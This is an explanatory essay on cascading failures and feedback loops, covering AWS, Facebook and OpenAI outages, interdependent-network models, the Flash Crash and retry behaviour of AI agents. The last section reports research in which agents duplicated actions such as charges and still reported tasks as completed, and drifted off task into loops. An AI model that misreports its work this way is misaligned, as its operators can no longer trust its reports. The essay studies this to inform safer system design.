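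Each machine regularly sent the program a status message listing all its pieces, and these lists became so long that they delayed messages from other machines. The program therefore treated healthy machines as failed and reassigned their work. The reassignment eventually overloaded a component that sets up secure connections, and customers saw errors from 2:45 p.m. Engineers reduced the less urgent traffic and added capacity for connections, and by 7:21 p.m. nearly all requests were going through normally. The other cells in the region kept working throughout, so dividing Kinesis into cells contained the original fault. However, several AWS services that relied on the affected cell had errors.

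### Blocked recovery

In October 2021 Facebook lost the backbone network that connects its data centres. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, were still working. But they were programmed to treat the loss of the backbone as a sign that they were unhealthy, so they stopped announcing their location to the rest of the Internet. This made Facebook's servers impossible to find and disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. The engineers' normal connection to the data centres and their separate emergency one were both down, so Facebook had to send people to the buildings.

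During the 2020 Kinesis outage, AWS couldn't update its public status page at first because the update tool required Cognito, which the outage had also affected. A backup tool with few dependencies worked, but support staff were less familiar with it and the updates were still late.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

The outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region lasted about 14½ hours, from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 to 2:20 p.m. the next day. Engineers had repaired the original fault by 2:25 a.m., about 12 hours before the outage ended. The table uses the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

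| Problem | Pacific time | Route | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing can find the DynamoDB database | 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m. | Shared dependency | Engineers repaired the DNS record by hand |
| EC2's lease manager is overloaded | 2:25 to 5:28 a.m. | Shared dependency, then self-sustaining overload | Engineers limited new work and restarted some of its machines |
| New machines wait for network settings | 5:28 to 10:36 a.m. | Load shifted in time | Engineers reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
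| Health checks remove healthy load balancers | 5:30 to 9:36 a.m. | False signals, then shifted load | Engineers turned off automatic failover |

The fault began in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records. A program called the Planner regularly writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, run in separate Availability Zones, and each can apply a plan independently. AWS uses three so that updates continue if one fails.

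An Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. On 19 October one Enactor made this check and then ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had applied a much newer plan and was deleting old ones. The slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted that old plan, which removed every network address from the record. The deletion also left all three Enactors, which were meant to back each other up, unable to make further updates.

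In *What caused the large AWS outage?*, Gergely points out that AWS doesn't explain why the first Enactor was slow, or why cleaning up an old plan should delete addresses in use. A check made as part of each change, instead of once at the start, would have prevented the old plan from replacing the new one.

DynamoDB was still running, but programs that looked up its address got an empty answer. Engineers traced the problem to DNS by 12:38 a.m. The failure had also broken some of their own tools, which they had to repair with temporary fixes before they could make further progress. Those fixes were in place by 1:15 a.m.

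EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, was slower to recover. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, because the problem was in EC2's control plane. A program there holds a lease on each physical server and renews it through a check every few minutes. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the first two and a half hours. EC2 can't start a virtual machine on a server without a lease.

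When DynamoDB returned, the lease manager tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse, and it was a metastable failure sustained by retries. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting some of the lease manager's machines. This emptied the queues, and every server had a lease by 5:28 a.m.

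That repair overloaded Network Manager, the program that distributes the network settings a new virtual machine needs before it can communicate. Hours of delayed changes reached it at once, and by 6:21 a.m. it was falling behind. Customers could start machines but couldn't connect to them. AWS's overview says new machines failed to start until 10:36 a.m., whereas its detailed account says some were starting by 5:28. In the overview, AWS may have counted machines without a connection as failures because they were useless to most customers.

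The delay also disrupted the health checks for Network Load Balancer, the service that distributes traffic among customers' machines. AWS was putting new machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The software kept removing capacity when a check failed and restoring it when a later check succeeded. These changes overloaded the checking system and delayed its results, which triggered automatic failover, which directs traffic away from a whole Availability Zone. Some applications didn't have enough capacity left in their other zones, and their users' connections failed.

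AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers didn't turn off automatic failover until 9:36. Turning it off brought all the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors, an hour before Network Manager caught up. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity failover can remove.

Other services had combinations of these problems. From 7:04 a.m., failed health checks caused software to shut down some of the machines behind Lambda while EC2 couldn't reliably replace them. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. The replacements couldn't start, so the affected databases stayed locked mid-repair. AWS operators restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after the DNS repair and well after the official end of the outage.

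A backup can also fail because its designers expected a different kind of fault. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, and it would have skipped the faulty account system if that system had returned errors. But the account system returned invalid answers instead, and the website accepted them and locked legitimate customers out for nearly three hours.

### The OpenAI outage of December 2024

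Failures that followed the first one took up most of the time in the AWS outage. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes an outage on 11 December 2024 that affected all the company's services for more than four hours. Engineers knew the cause almost immediately but couldn't reach the system they needed in order to fix it.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts, stops and keeps track of software on many machines. Each cluster has its own control plane. To make its systems more reliable, OpenAI added a monitoring service that made every machine in a cluster send requests to that control plane. Each request took a lot of work to process, and the work increased with the size of the cluster. If it increased in proportion, the total load grew with the square of the size, so a cluster with ten times as many machines would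 have a hundred times the load. That would explain why a test on a smaller cluster found no problem. Before the release, engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the monitoring service used, but not how much load it put on the control plane.

The services that answer users can mostly run without the control plane, but they need DNS to find one another, and Kubernetes DNS depends on the control plane. Each machine kept copies of recent DNS answers, which expired over about 20 minutes. During that time everything appeared to work, and the release continued to more clusters. Once the copies expired, the machines sent far more DNS requests, which put even more load on the control plane.

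The first alert came at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice. The fix was to remove the monitoring service, but this required the control plane, which the monitoring service had overloaded. Engineers tried three ways to regain access at the same time: shrinking the clusters, blocking access to resource-intensive control-plane functions, and giving the control plane more capacity. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m. and the last at 7:38. Part of the later delay came from a thundering herd, in which many services downloaded what they needed at once, and this required more manual work.

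OpenAI acknowledges that it had no guaranteed way to reach an overloaded control plane. It doesn't say which of the three methods helped most, so its report is weak evidence for choosing among them.

Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that a system meant to improve reliability caused the incident. The same was true of the redundant Enactors at AWS and the automatic failover. Perrow's objection that safety devices add new interactions applies to all three, although the incident reports don't record how many outages these devices prevented.

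### Modelling interdependent networks

Physicists have studied a simplified version of the shared-dependency problem. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues give the example of a power grid and a communication network. The network's computers need electricity from the power stations, and the power stations need those computers for control.

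The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and random links within each. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node in either network works only if its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

The cascade begins when some nodes in network A fail at random. Their partners in network B fail too, and B breaks into pieces. The nodes outside B's largest piece stop working, so their partners in A fail, which breaks up A further. This continues until no more nodes fail.

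If each node has k links on average and a share p of the nodes survives the initial damage, the paper's equations reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^2

where P is the share of nodes still working at the end. The term e^(−kP) is the chance that none of a node's links leads to the working group. To keep working, a node must survive the initial damage and have at least one such link, and its partner must have one in the other network, which is why the bracket is squared. For a single network there is no partner, and the equation is P = p(1 − e^(−kP)). The table gives the results for networks with four links per node.

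| Nodes removed at the start | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 84% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes are gone. The interdependent pair still has more than a third of its nodes working after an initial loss of 38%, but losing one more percentage point destroys it. At that threshold the loop gain reaches 1, meaning that each extra node lost in A causes the loss of another in A through B. In general, an interdependent pair survives only if kp is at least about 2.46, compared with 1 for a single network.

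Buldyrev and colleagues also found that having a few very well-connected nodes makes a single network more resistant to random failures but makes a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A well-connected node may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network, and it fails when that node is cut off.

Some power stations can run without the communication network, and some computers have their own power supply. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore lets only some of the nodes depend on the other network. With enough independent nodes, the collapse becomes gradual, though failures still pass back and forth between the networks. If both networks have the same average number of links per node and every node in B depends on A, the collapse becomes gradual when fewer than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B.

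Making some parts independent may prevent sudden collapse, but this depends on the network's layout. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) examines networks laid out as square grids, in which each node connects only to its neighbours. If even a small share of the nodes in one such network depend on nodes in another, the collapse is abrupt. Real power grids and roads lie between a square grid and a random network, so results for either layout don't establish a safe level of dependence for them.

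The model leaves out load, queues and repair. Surviving nodes work as well as before no matter how many others have failed, so nothing in the model corresponds to the eight servers at 106%. It has no delays, so it can't represent stored data that keeps a service going for an hour or a cache that hides a fault for 20 minutes. Failed nodes never come back, so it also can't represent what happened to EC2's lease manager, which became overloaded because DynamoDB had recovered.

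Making these models more realistic can reverse the conclusion. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, compared simple models of this type with models that include the physics of electricity. In the physical models, connecting the power grid more closely to a communication network made it less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case. So the number of dependencies is a poor guide to risk unless we also know what they do, since a communication link might spread a fault or help to control it.

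### When repairs depend on each other

In *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, Danziger and Barabási (2020) argue that there is little evidence that failures pass back and forth between real infrastructure networks in the way Buldyrev and colleagues describe. They think networks are more often linked through repair. For example, a flooded road can prevent a crew from reaching a broken power line, even though the flooded road didn't cut off the electricity.

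In their model, the repair rate for a power line is

r = r_0(1 − αd)

where r_0 is the normal rate, d is the share of the nearby support network that is damaged, and α measures how much the repair depends on it. If α is 1 and half the nearby roads are flooded, repairs take place at half the normal rate. If all of them are flooded, repairs stop.

In a study of more than five million US power outages from 2019, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95% of the time for most utilities, but after large disasters there were fewer repairs than this pattern predicts. Either blocked roads or a shortage of crews could cause this. A storm that flooded roads around Houston, Texas, helps separate the two explanations. Of the outages within 5 kilometres of a flooded road, 40% were still unrepaired after ten hours. More than 30 kilometres away, the figure was under 5%, and repairs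 were as fast as without a storm. A general shortage of crews should have slowed repairs everywhere. However, power lines near the floods may also have been more badly damaged, which would explain some of the difference.

When two networks each need the other for repairs, the model can have two stable states. Both networks recover from a small amount of damage, but after enough damage neither can be repaired, because each needs the other to be working first. This can happen even when repairs are normally fast. OpenAI's engineers had a similar problem when they needed the control plane to remove the program that was overloading it. They recovered because they could reduce the load from outside, an option the model doesn't include.

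Danziger and Barabási also dispute the usual account of the September 2003 blackout in Italy, which researchers often cite as an example of failures passing back and forth between a power grid and its communication network. In their reading, the communication failures prolonged the blackout by making it harder for operators to talk to one another, but didn't cause further power failures.

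## When automated systems react to each other

Failures can escalate even when no queue is overloaded and nothing has broken. If two automated systems each use the other's output as their input, a change in one system returns to it through the other, and the change grows with every round if the loop gain is above 1. The outputs might be prices, trades or status messages, and AI agents that exchange messages can form the same kind of loop.

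### Two booksellers and a $23 million book

In spring 2011 a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print reference work, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes watching the page and working out the rules behind the two prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

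Each rule makes sense by itself. The first keeps profnath's price just below that of its only competitor for new copies. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one, so it had to charge more than profnath.

One round of both rules multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268, so the price rose by about 27% a day and doubled every ln 2/ln 1.268 = 2.9 rounds, or just under three days. Eisen's rules closely predict the peak price. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's first observed price as $2,198,177.95, and ten rounds bring that to within $100 of its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

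The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook then cut its own to $134.97, still about 1.27 times profnath's price. If bordeebook had started near $135 and the rules had always run once a day, the climb to the peak would have taken about 51 days. Neither seller seems to have checked the price for weeks.

A bigger discount by profnath would not have fixed the problem. If it had charged less than 0.787 times bordeebook's price, the loop gain would have been below 1, but both prices would have fallen towards zero. For the prices to settle at a sensible level, at least one seller has to use some information from outside the loop, such as what the book cost. Suppose profnath took the average of $100 and 0.9983 times bordeebook's price. The loop gain would halve to 0.634, and profnath's price, p, would settle where

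p = 50 + 0.634p

This gives about $137 for profnath and $174 for bordeebook. A price cap is simpler and works at any loop gain. If profnath never charged more than $150, bordeebook's price would stop rising at $190.59. Eisen noted that neither seller's software had such a sanity check.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators responsible for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth roughly $50,000.

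The market was already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. In an earlier large sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

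The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, who use computers to buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in all. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

Under such a rule, the program's own sales can cause it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands k times within a minute, including the first sale. The program then sells another 0.09k contracts in response, so the loop gain is 0.09k. If the first buyer keeps the contract, k is 1 and the gain is only 0.09, but if the contract changes hands more than 11 times, the gain is above 1. This calculation leaves out the other sellers who were reacting to the falling price, so the market as a whole could spiral at a lower k.

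Trading became circular near the end. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, many of them with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had fallen to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. The high volume still made the market look liquid, as if people were ready to buy or sell large amounts near the current price.

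At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that this safeguard triggers when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about 0.6% at the time. Stop orders are orders to buy or sell automatically once the price reaches a set level. During the pause, traders could still submit, change and cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

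The pause probably helped, because it stopped the trading that was driving the loop and gave buyers time to return. But a single event can't show whether the price would have recovered anyway. Waddell & Reed's program kept running until about 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and about 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while the price was rising. Its selling alone therefore can't explain the fall, which also depended on the shortage of buyers.

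A second crisis hit individual shares at about 2:45 p.m. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses removed buyers from the market. Some firms switched to manual trading and couldn't keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Others withdrew, leaving only placeholder offers far from any realistic price, which they posted because a rule required them to always quote one. With no other buyers or sellers left for some shares, automatic orders traded against these offers at prices as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

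### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports the company's argument that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, and that the E-mini rose during part of its sale. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* reports that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, similarly objected that such sales were too small or too common to explain the crash. But the regulators found only two single-day sales programs at least as large in the previous 12 months, one of them by the same company. A sale that is safe on a normal day can also be dangerous when more than half of the offers to buy are already gone.

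CME Group, which owns the exchange, maintained that the E-mini market stayed orderly while share trading was in crisis. Around the height of the crisis, the price range of a fund tracking the same index was up to five times the E-mini's. But that comparison mostly covers the minutes after the pause, so it is weak evidence about the fall that came before.

Researchers have also disagreed about how the program sold. The market-data firm Nanex argued that the program never placed orders for immediate sale, which would mean that it waited for buyers and did not push the price down directly. Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, later found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell at once at the best available price.

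Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts involved, to find out whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They compared traders' holdings with prices second by second. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before for high-frequency traders, but it changed for slower traders who also bought and sold within the day. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

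High-frequency traders could still have contributed without changing their behaviour, because the same behaviour has different effects when there are few other buyers. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of everyone else. Their conclusion isn't fully independent support for the regulators' report, which relied partly on an early version of the paper. All four researchers had also worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

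In April 2015 British police arrested the futures trader Navinder Singh Sarao at the request of the United States, which accused him of spoofing, or placing orders without intending to trade. According to Nautilus, US authorities alleged that his large sell orders for S&P 500 futures were meant to mislead other traders about how much selling there was, and that he had used this method on the day of the crash. Such orders could feed a loop because trading programs use other traders' orders as an input. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash.

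In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the trades leading up to the crash and supported the regulators' explanation. FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010* quotes their conclusion that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. They also built a simulation in which the market becomes unstable when liquidity is low. Because they based the simulation on the regulators' ideas, it shows that the regulators' explanation can work, but not that it is what happened.

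The best-supported explanation combines a market with few buyers, a sales program that ignored the price, and fast traders who would hold only a few thousand contracts. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, likewise concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". It is less clear how much Sarao's orders added to the shortage of buyers.

### Oscillation at a gaming platform

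The booksellers' loop pushed prices in one direction, but two systems can also keep each other swinging back and forth. Farahbakhsh and colleagues, citing the company's internal report, say this happened at a large commercial gaming platform. They use the incident to illustrate their theory of metastable faults.

The platform's cluster manager is designed to keep a minimum number of servers active and hold others idle as spares. Each active server regularly sends it a short message called a heartbeat. If a server's heartbeats stop, the manager treats the server as crashed, sends it a sleep command and sends a wake command to an idle one.

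This plan had two weaknesses. An overloaded server could be too busy to send heartbeats, and the manager would then treat it as crashed. Waking a server took much longer than putting one to sleep, possibly because the platform had to prepare a new virtual machine.

Suppose the service needs ten active servers and three crash. The manager starts waking three replacements. Meanwhile, the remaining seven must do the work of ten, so they miss their heartbeats. The manager immediately puts them to sleep and starts waking seven more. When the first three replacements come online, they are overloaded too, and the manager puts them to sleep. The next seven may then come online with no other servers active. The service has plenty of healthy servers, but it recovers only if enough of them are awake at the same time.

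At the gaming platform, the number of active servers kept swinging even after the crashed ones had recovered. Lost messages and queueing delays played no part. Farahbakhsh and colleagues reproduced the swings in a model with 40 servers, which supports their explanation. But they assumed in the model that servers miss heartbeats whenever too few are active, so the result isn't independent evidence that this happened in the real system.

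Their remedy is to delay the order to sleep until the replacements are awake. If waking a server takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10 seconds for a heartbeat, the delay should exceed 70 seconds, because the manager may start waking some replacements up to 10 seconds after others. The manager also has to record which servers are waking up and which are due to sleep, so it doesn't send a wake-up order to one that is already active. With this change the service recovers in the model even though overloaded servers still miss heartbeats.

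The drawback is that a server that really is faulty stays active for longer. The paper's proof also leaves out any backlog that servers still have to clear once enough of them are awake. Engineers would have to measure how long waking takes, and a delay based on a normal day could be too short during an outage that slows virtual machines.

### Why delay causes oscillation

Scaling software that works from old measurements can overshoot because it keeps responding to an error that it has already dealt with. Whether the swings die out depends on the length of the delay and the size of each correction. Suppose a service is 10 servers short, and every minute its scaling software adds or removes a share k of the shortage it measures. With up-to-date measurements, the shortage e after each minute is

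e_(t+1) = e_t − k × e_t

If k is 1, the software fixes the whole shortage in one minute. If its measurements are a minute old, the equation becomes

e_(t+1) = e_t − k × e_(t−1)

The table shows the results if there was no shortage before minute 0. Negative numbers mean too many servers.

| Minute | Full correction, current data | Full correction, data one minute old | Quarter correction, data one minute old |
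|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | −10 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 10 | 1.1 |

With old data, the number of servers never settles if the software makes the full correction each time. At minute 2 the service has the right number of servers, but the software is still responding to the shortage from minute 1 and adds 10 more. The swings grow if k is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. The software avoids overshooting altogether only if k is at most a quarter.

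Longer delays require gentler corrections. When the data are ten minutes old, the swings die out only if k is below about 0.15. Gentler corrections also slow the response to real shortages, so shortening the delay is usually better where possible. Software can also keep track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. If the scaling software subtracted the servers it had already ordered from the shortage, it could make the full correction without overshooting, even with old data.

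The gaming platform had a less regular version of this problem, because one of the manager's two corrections was much slower than the other. In October 2025, AWS's health checks also repeatedly removed and restored capacity because new machines received their network settings late. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite another oscillation, between a load balancer and a program that managed power use.

### What could interrupt each loop

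| Case | What was coupled | Speed | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booksellers | Each seller's price to the other's | One round a day | Either seller, or a price cap |
| Flash Crash | Sales to trading volume, and trading to prices | A fall of over 5% in four and a half minutes | The exchange's automatic pause |
| Gaming platform | Sleep and wake-up orders to heartbeats | Set by the time needed to wake a server | A change to the cluster manager's timing |

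The booksellers' loop was the slowest and the easiest to stop, since either seller could have broken it by changing one price. It lasted so long because nobody was watching, and it probably did little harm because nobody was likely to buy the book. In the E-mini market, the final 1.7% drop took about 15 seconds, so only an automatic safeguard could have responded in time.

Where a safeguard acts also matters. The exchange stopped all E-mini trading at once and reopened it with an auction, so buyers and sellers came back together. The trading firms' own pauses took effect separately, while other automatic orders kept arriving. The cluster manager had a similar problem because it removed each server that seemed to have failed without checking whether the rest could carry the load.

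## AI agents as users and operators of services

AI agents call the same services as other software, and some companies also let agents deploy and repair those services. An agent that calls a service adds another layer of retries, in which a language model decides what to do after a failure. An agent that operates a service can change it faster than a person could check the changes.

### One failed tool call

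Suppose an agent has to open a support ticket while the ticket service is down. The tool wrapper, the code that turns the model's output into a request, passes the request to a client library, which sends it over the network. If the request fails, the library, the wrapper, the model and the orchestrator may each try again.

| Layer | What it repeats | Attempts | Calls to the service so far |
|---|---|---|---|
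| Client library | The network request | 3 | 3 |
| Tool wrapper | The call to the library | 3 | 9 |
| Model | The tool call | 3 | 27 |
| Orchestrator | The whole task | 2 | 54 |

The service receives 54 calls only if every call fails. If calls failed at random half the time, the average would again be about two. A toolchain can also have more layers, such as Reflect and Retry, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit that *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists among its references. One more layer with three attempts would raise the worst case to 162 calls.

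The model receives only one error message for every nine failed requests, with no indication of the other eight failures. If the orchestrator restarts the task, the agent may also repeat earlier steps that succeeded, such as emailing a customer.

### What a model can do after an error

After a request fails, a client library sends the same request again, but an AI agent can reword it or switch to another tool. The agent can also treat a permanent error, such as a missing permission, as temporary and keep trying. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for AI assistants, sorts agents' responses to errors into four types: changing the arguments, switching tools, repeating the call exactly, and giving up. Its recovery score counts only the first two as good responses.

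Changing a failed request before retrying it is reasonable if the agent has misspelled a file name. If the error is permanent, giving up may be the best response. After a timeout, repeating the exact request is often safest, provided the service can recognise it as a repeat.

An agent that rewords a request when it retries can bypass some of a service's protections. A cache may hold the answer to a search for flights to Rome on 3 May but not to a search for 2 to 4 May. Request coalescing can't merge the two searches, and a retry budget that counts only exact repeats would treat the second as new traffic. These effects are inferred from how the protections work, not from measurements of agent traffic.

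### Repeating an action that may have worked

The most harmful retries repeat an action that isn't idempotent, such as charging a card. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied them with Limbo, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes, most with an injected fault such as a timeout. Li normally instructed the models to make sure every action happened exactly once, and graded them against a record of what the services had actually done.

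Frontier models duplicated an action in 0.5% of episodes when it had worked and only the reply was lost, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. But when the original request was still in progress, frontier models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing and sent a second request, and both took effect. An overloaded service is likely to produce this situation, because a request that has timed out may still be in the queue.

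Checking can't fully solve the problem, as Li proves by comparing a lost request with a slow one. The two look the same to the agent until the slow request takes effect. An agent that always completes the task when a request is lost must eventually resend it, and if the original was only slow, it could still take effect afterwards. Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services do.

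A better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. When Li made the services accept a key on every write, agents supplied one in 98% of episodes, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the retry.

Li also tested retries that the client software makes without telling the model. These retries cut the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%, probably because the software resends a request before the model can check. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so their reports are a poor way to find these errors. Since Li chose which faults to inject, the percentages don't show how often agents duplicate actions in everyday use.

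Newer models may duplicate fewer requests. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) quotes Li's duplicate rates for requests still in progress, which were 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for the later GPT-6 Astra.

One experiment shows that a model's decision can depend on small differences in wording. After a timeout, each model could retry safely by reusing the original key, but the prompt also displayed a second, invalid key. When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in only 10 of 40 decisions. When the prompt called it an "Alternative key string", the model did so in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. An ordinary retry loop would reuse the original key regardless of the label. The test used only four software tasks and a deliberate distraction, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

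### What extra steps cost

Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. An agent's context is everything the model has to read at each step, including earlier tool calls and their results. If every step adds 2,000 tokens and the orchestrator resends the whole context each time, the model reads 2,000 tokens at step 1, 4,000 at step 2 and so on. The total for n steps is

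2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)

An agent that needs 10 steps when everything works therefore processes 110,000 tokens. With five failed attempts, it takes 15 steps and processes 240,000 tokens, more than twice as many.

Prompt caching reduces the price of this repetition. The provider keeps the results of processing the start of the context and charges less for that part if the next request begins with the same text. The table assumes that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, and it excludes the model's output and any extra charge for storing text in the cache.

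| Steps | Tokens processed | New tokens | Reused tokens | Cost with caching, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 | 29,000 |
| 15 | 240,000 | 30,000 | 210,000 | 51,000 |
| 30 | 930,000 | 60,000 | 870,000 | 147,000 |

Caching makes long runs much cheaper, but doubling the number of steps from 15 to 30 still nearly triples the cost. Providers delete cached text after a period without use. If the cache expired just before step 15, the model would have to read 28,000 earlier tokens at full price, raising the cost of the run by about half. A long wait before a retry could let the cache expire, so caching gives agents' owners a reason to avoid the long delays that help an overloaded service.

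Retries by the client library or tool wrapper use no tokens, because neither calls the model. Token prices can therefore discourage extra attempts by the model and the orchestrator, but not the nine network requests inside each tool call.

### Repeated calls and endless loops

In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled the types of failure in 310 runs from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents investigate faults in computer systems. Failed runs had an average of 2.6 types of failure with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

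Repetition alone was a poor predictor of failure. More than 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, and engineers also check a measurement several times to see whether a repair is working. Failing to recognise when to stop was a better predictor. In about a quarter of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 drifted from the task, often because it met a minor tool error and began debugging its own investigation scripts. The study counts types of failure rather than requests, so it doesn't show how much load this behaviour added.

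On *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and had an accuracy of 23.4%, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and reached 41.3%. Weaker models often called similar tools again without learning anything new. However, *EmailBench* (2026), which tests agents on office work, notes that repeated calls may instead come from an agent reading successive pages of results or looking up several items.

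An agent can also get stuck in a loop that has no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for such loops. Their software flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects (0.7% of those searched). Seventeen of the confirmed cases were retry loops.

A retry loop in the LiteRAG project requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until the program can read the answer. If the model keeps getting the format wrong, the loop continues even though every service is working normally. Hou and colleagues judged that 65 of the 68 loops could run up charges for model use, while only 5 could exhaust an outside tool's rate limit, so most of the extra load would probably fall on model providers.

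These loops were found by reading code and were not observed running. Most would end as soon as the model gave a suitable answer. However, the 0.7% figure is probably too low, because the search covered only Python projects and a comparison with other methods revealed seven loops that it had missed.

### What GitHub reports about agent traffic

Coding agents depend heavily on GitHub, which stores code and runs automated tests. In an April update, GitHub (2026) said its traffic was rising mainly because of the rapid growth of software development by agents. In October 2025 it had begun a plan to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February it was designing for 30 times its current scale. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) rose after April from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion a month.

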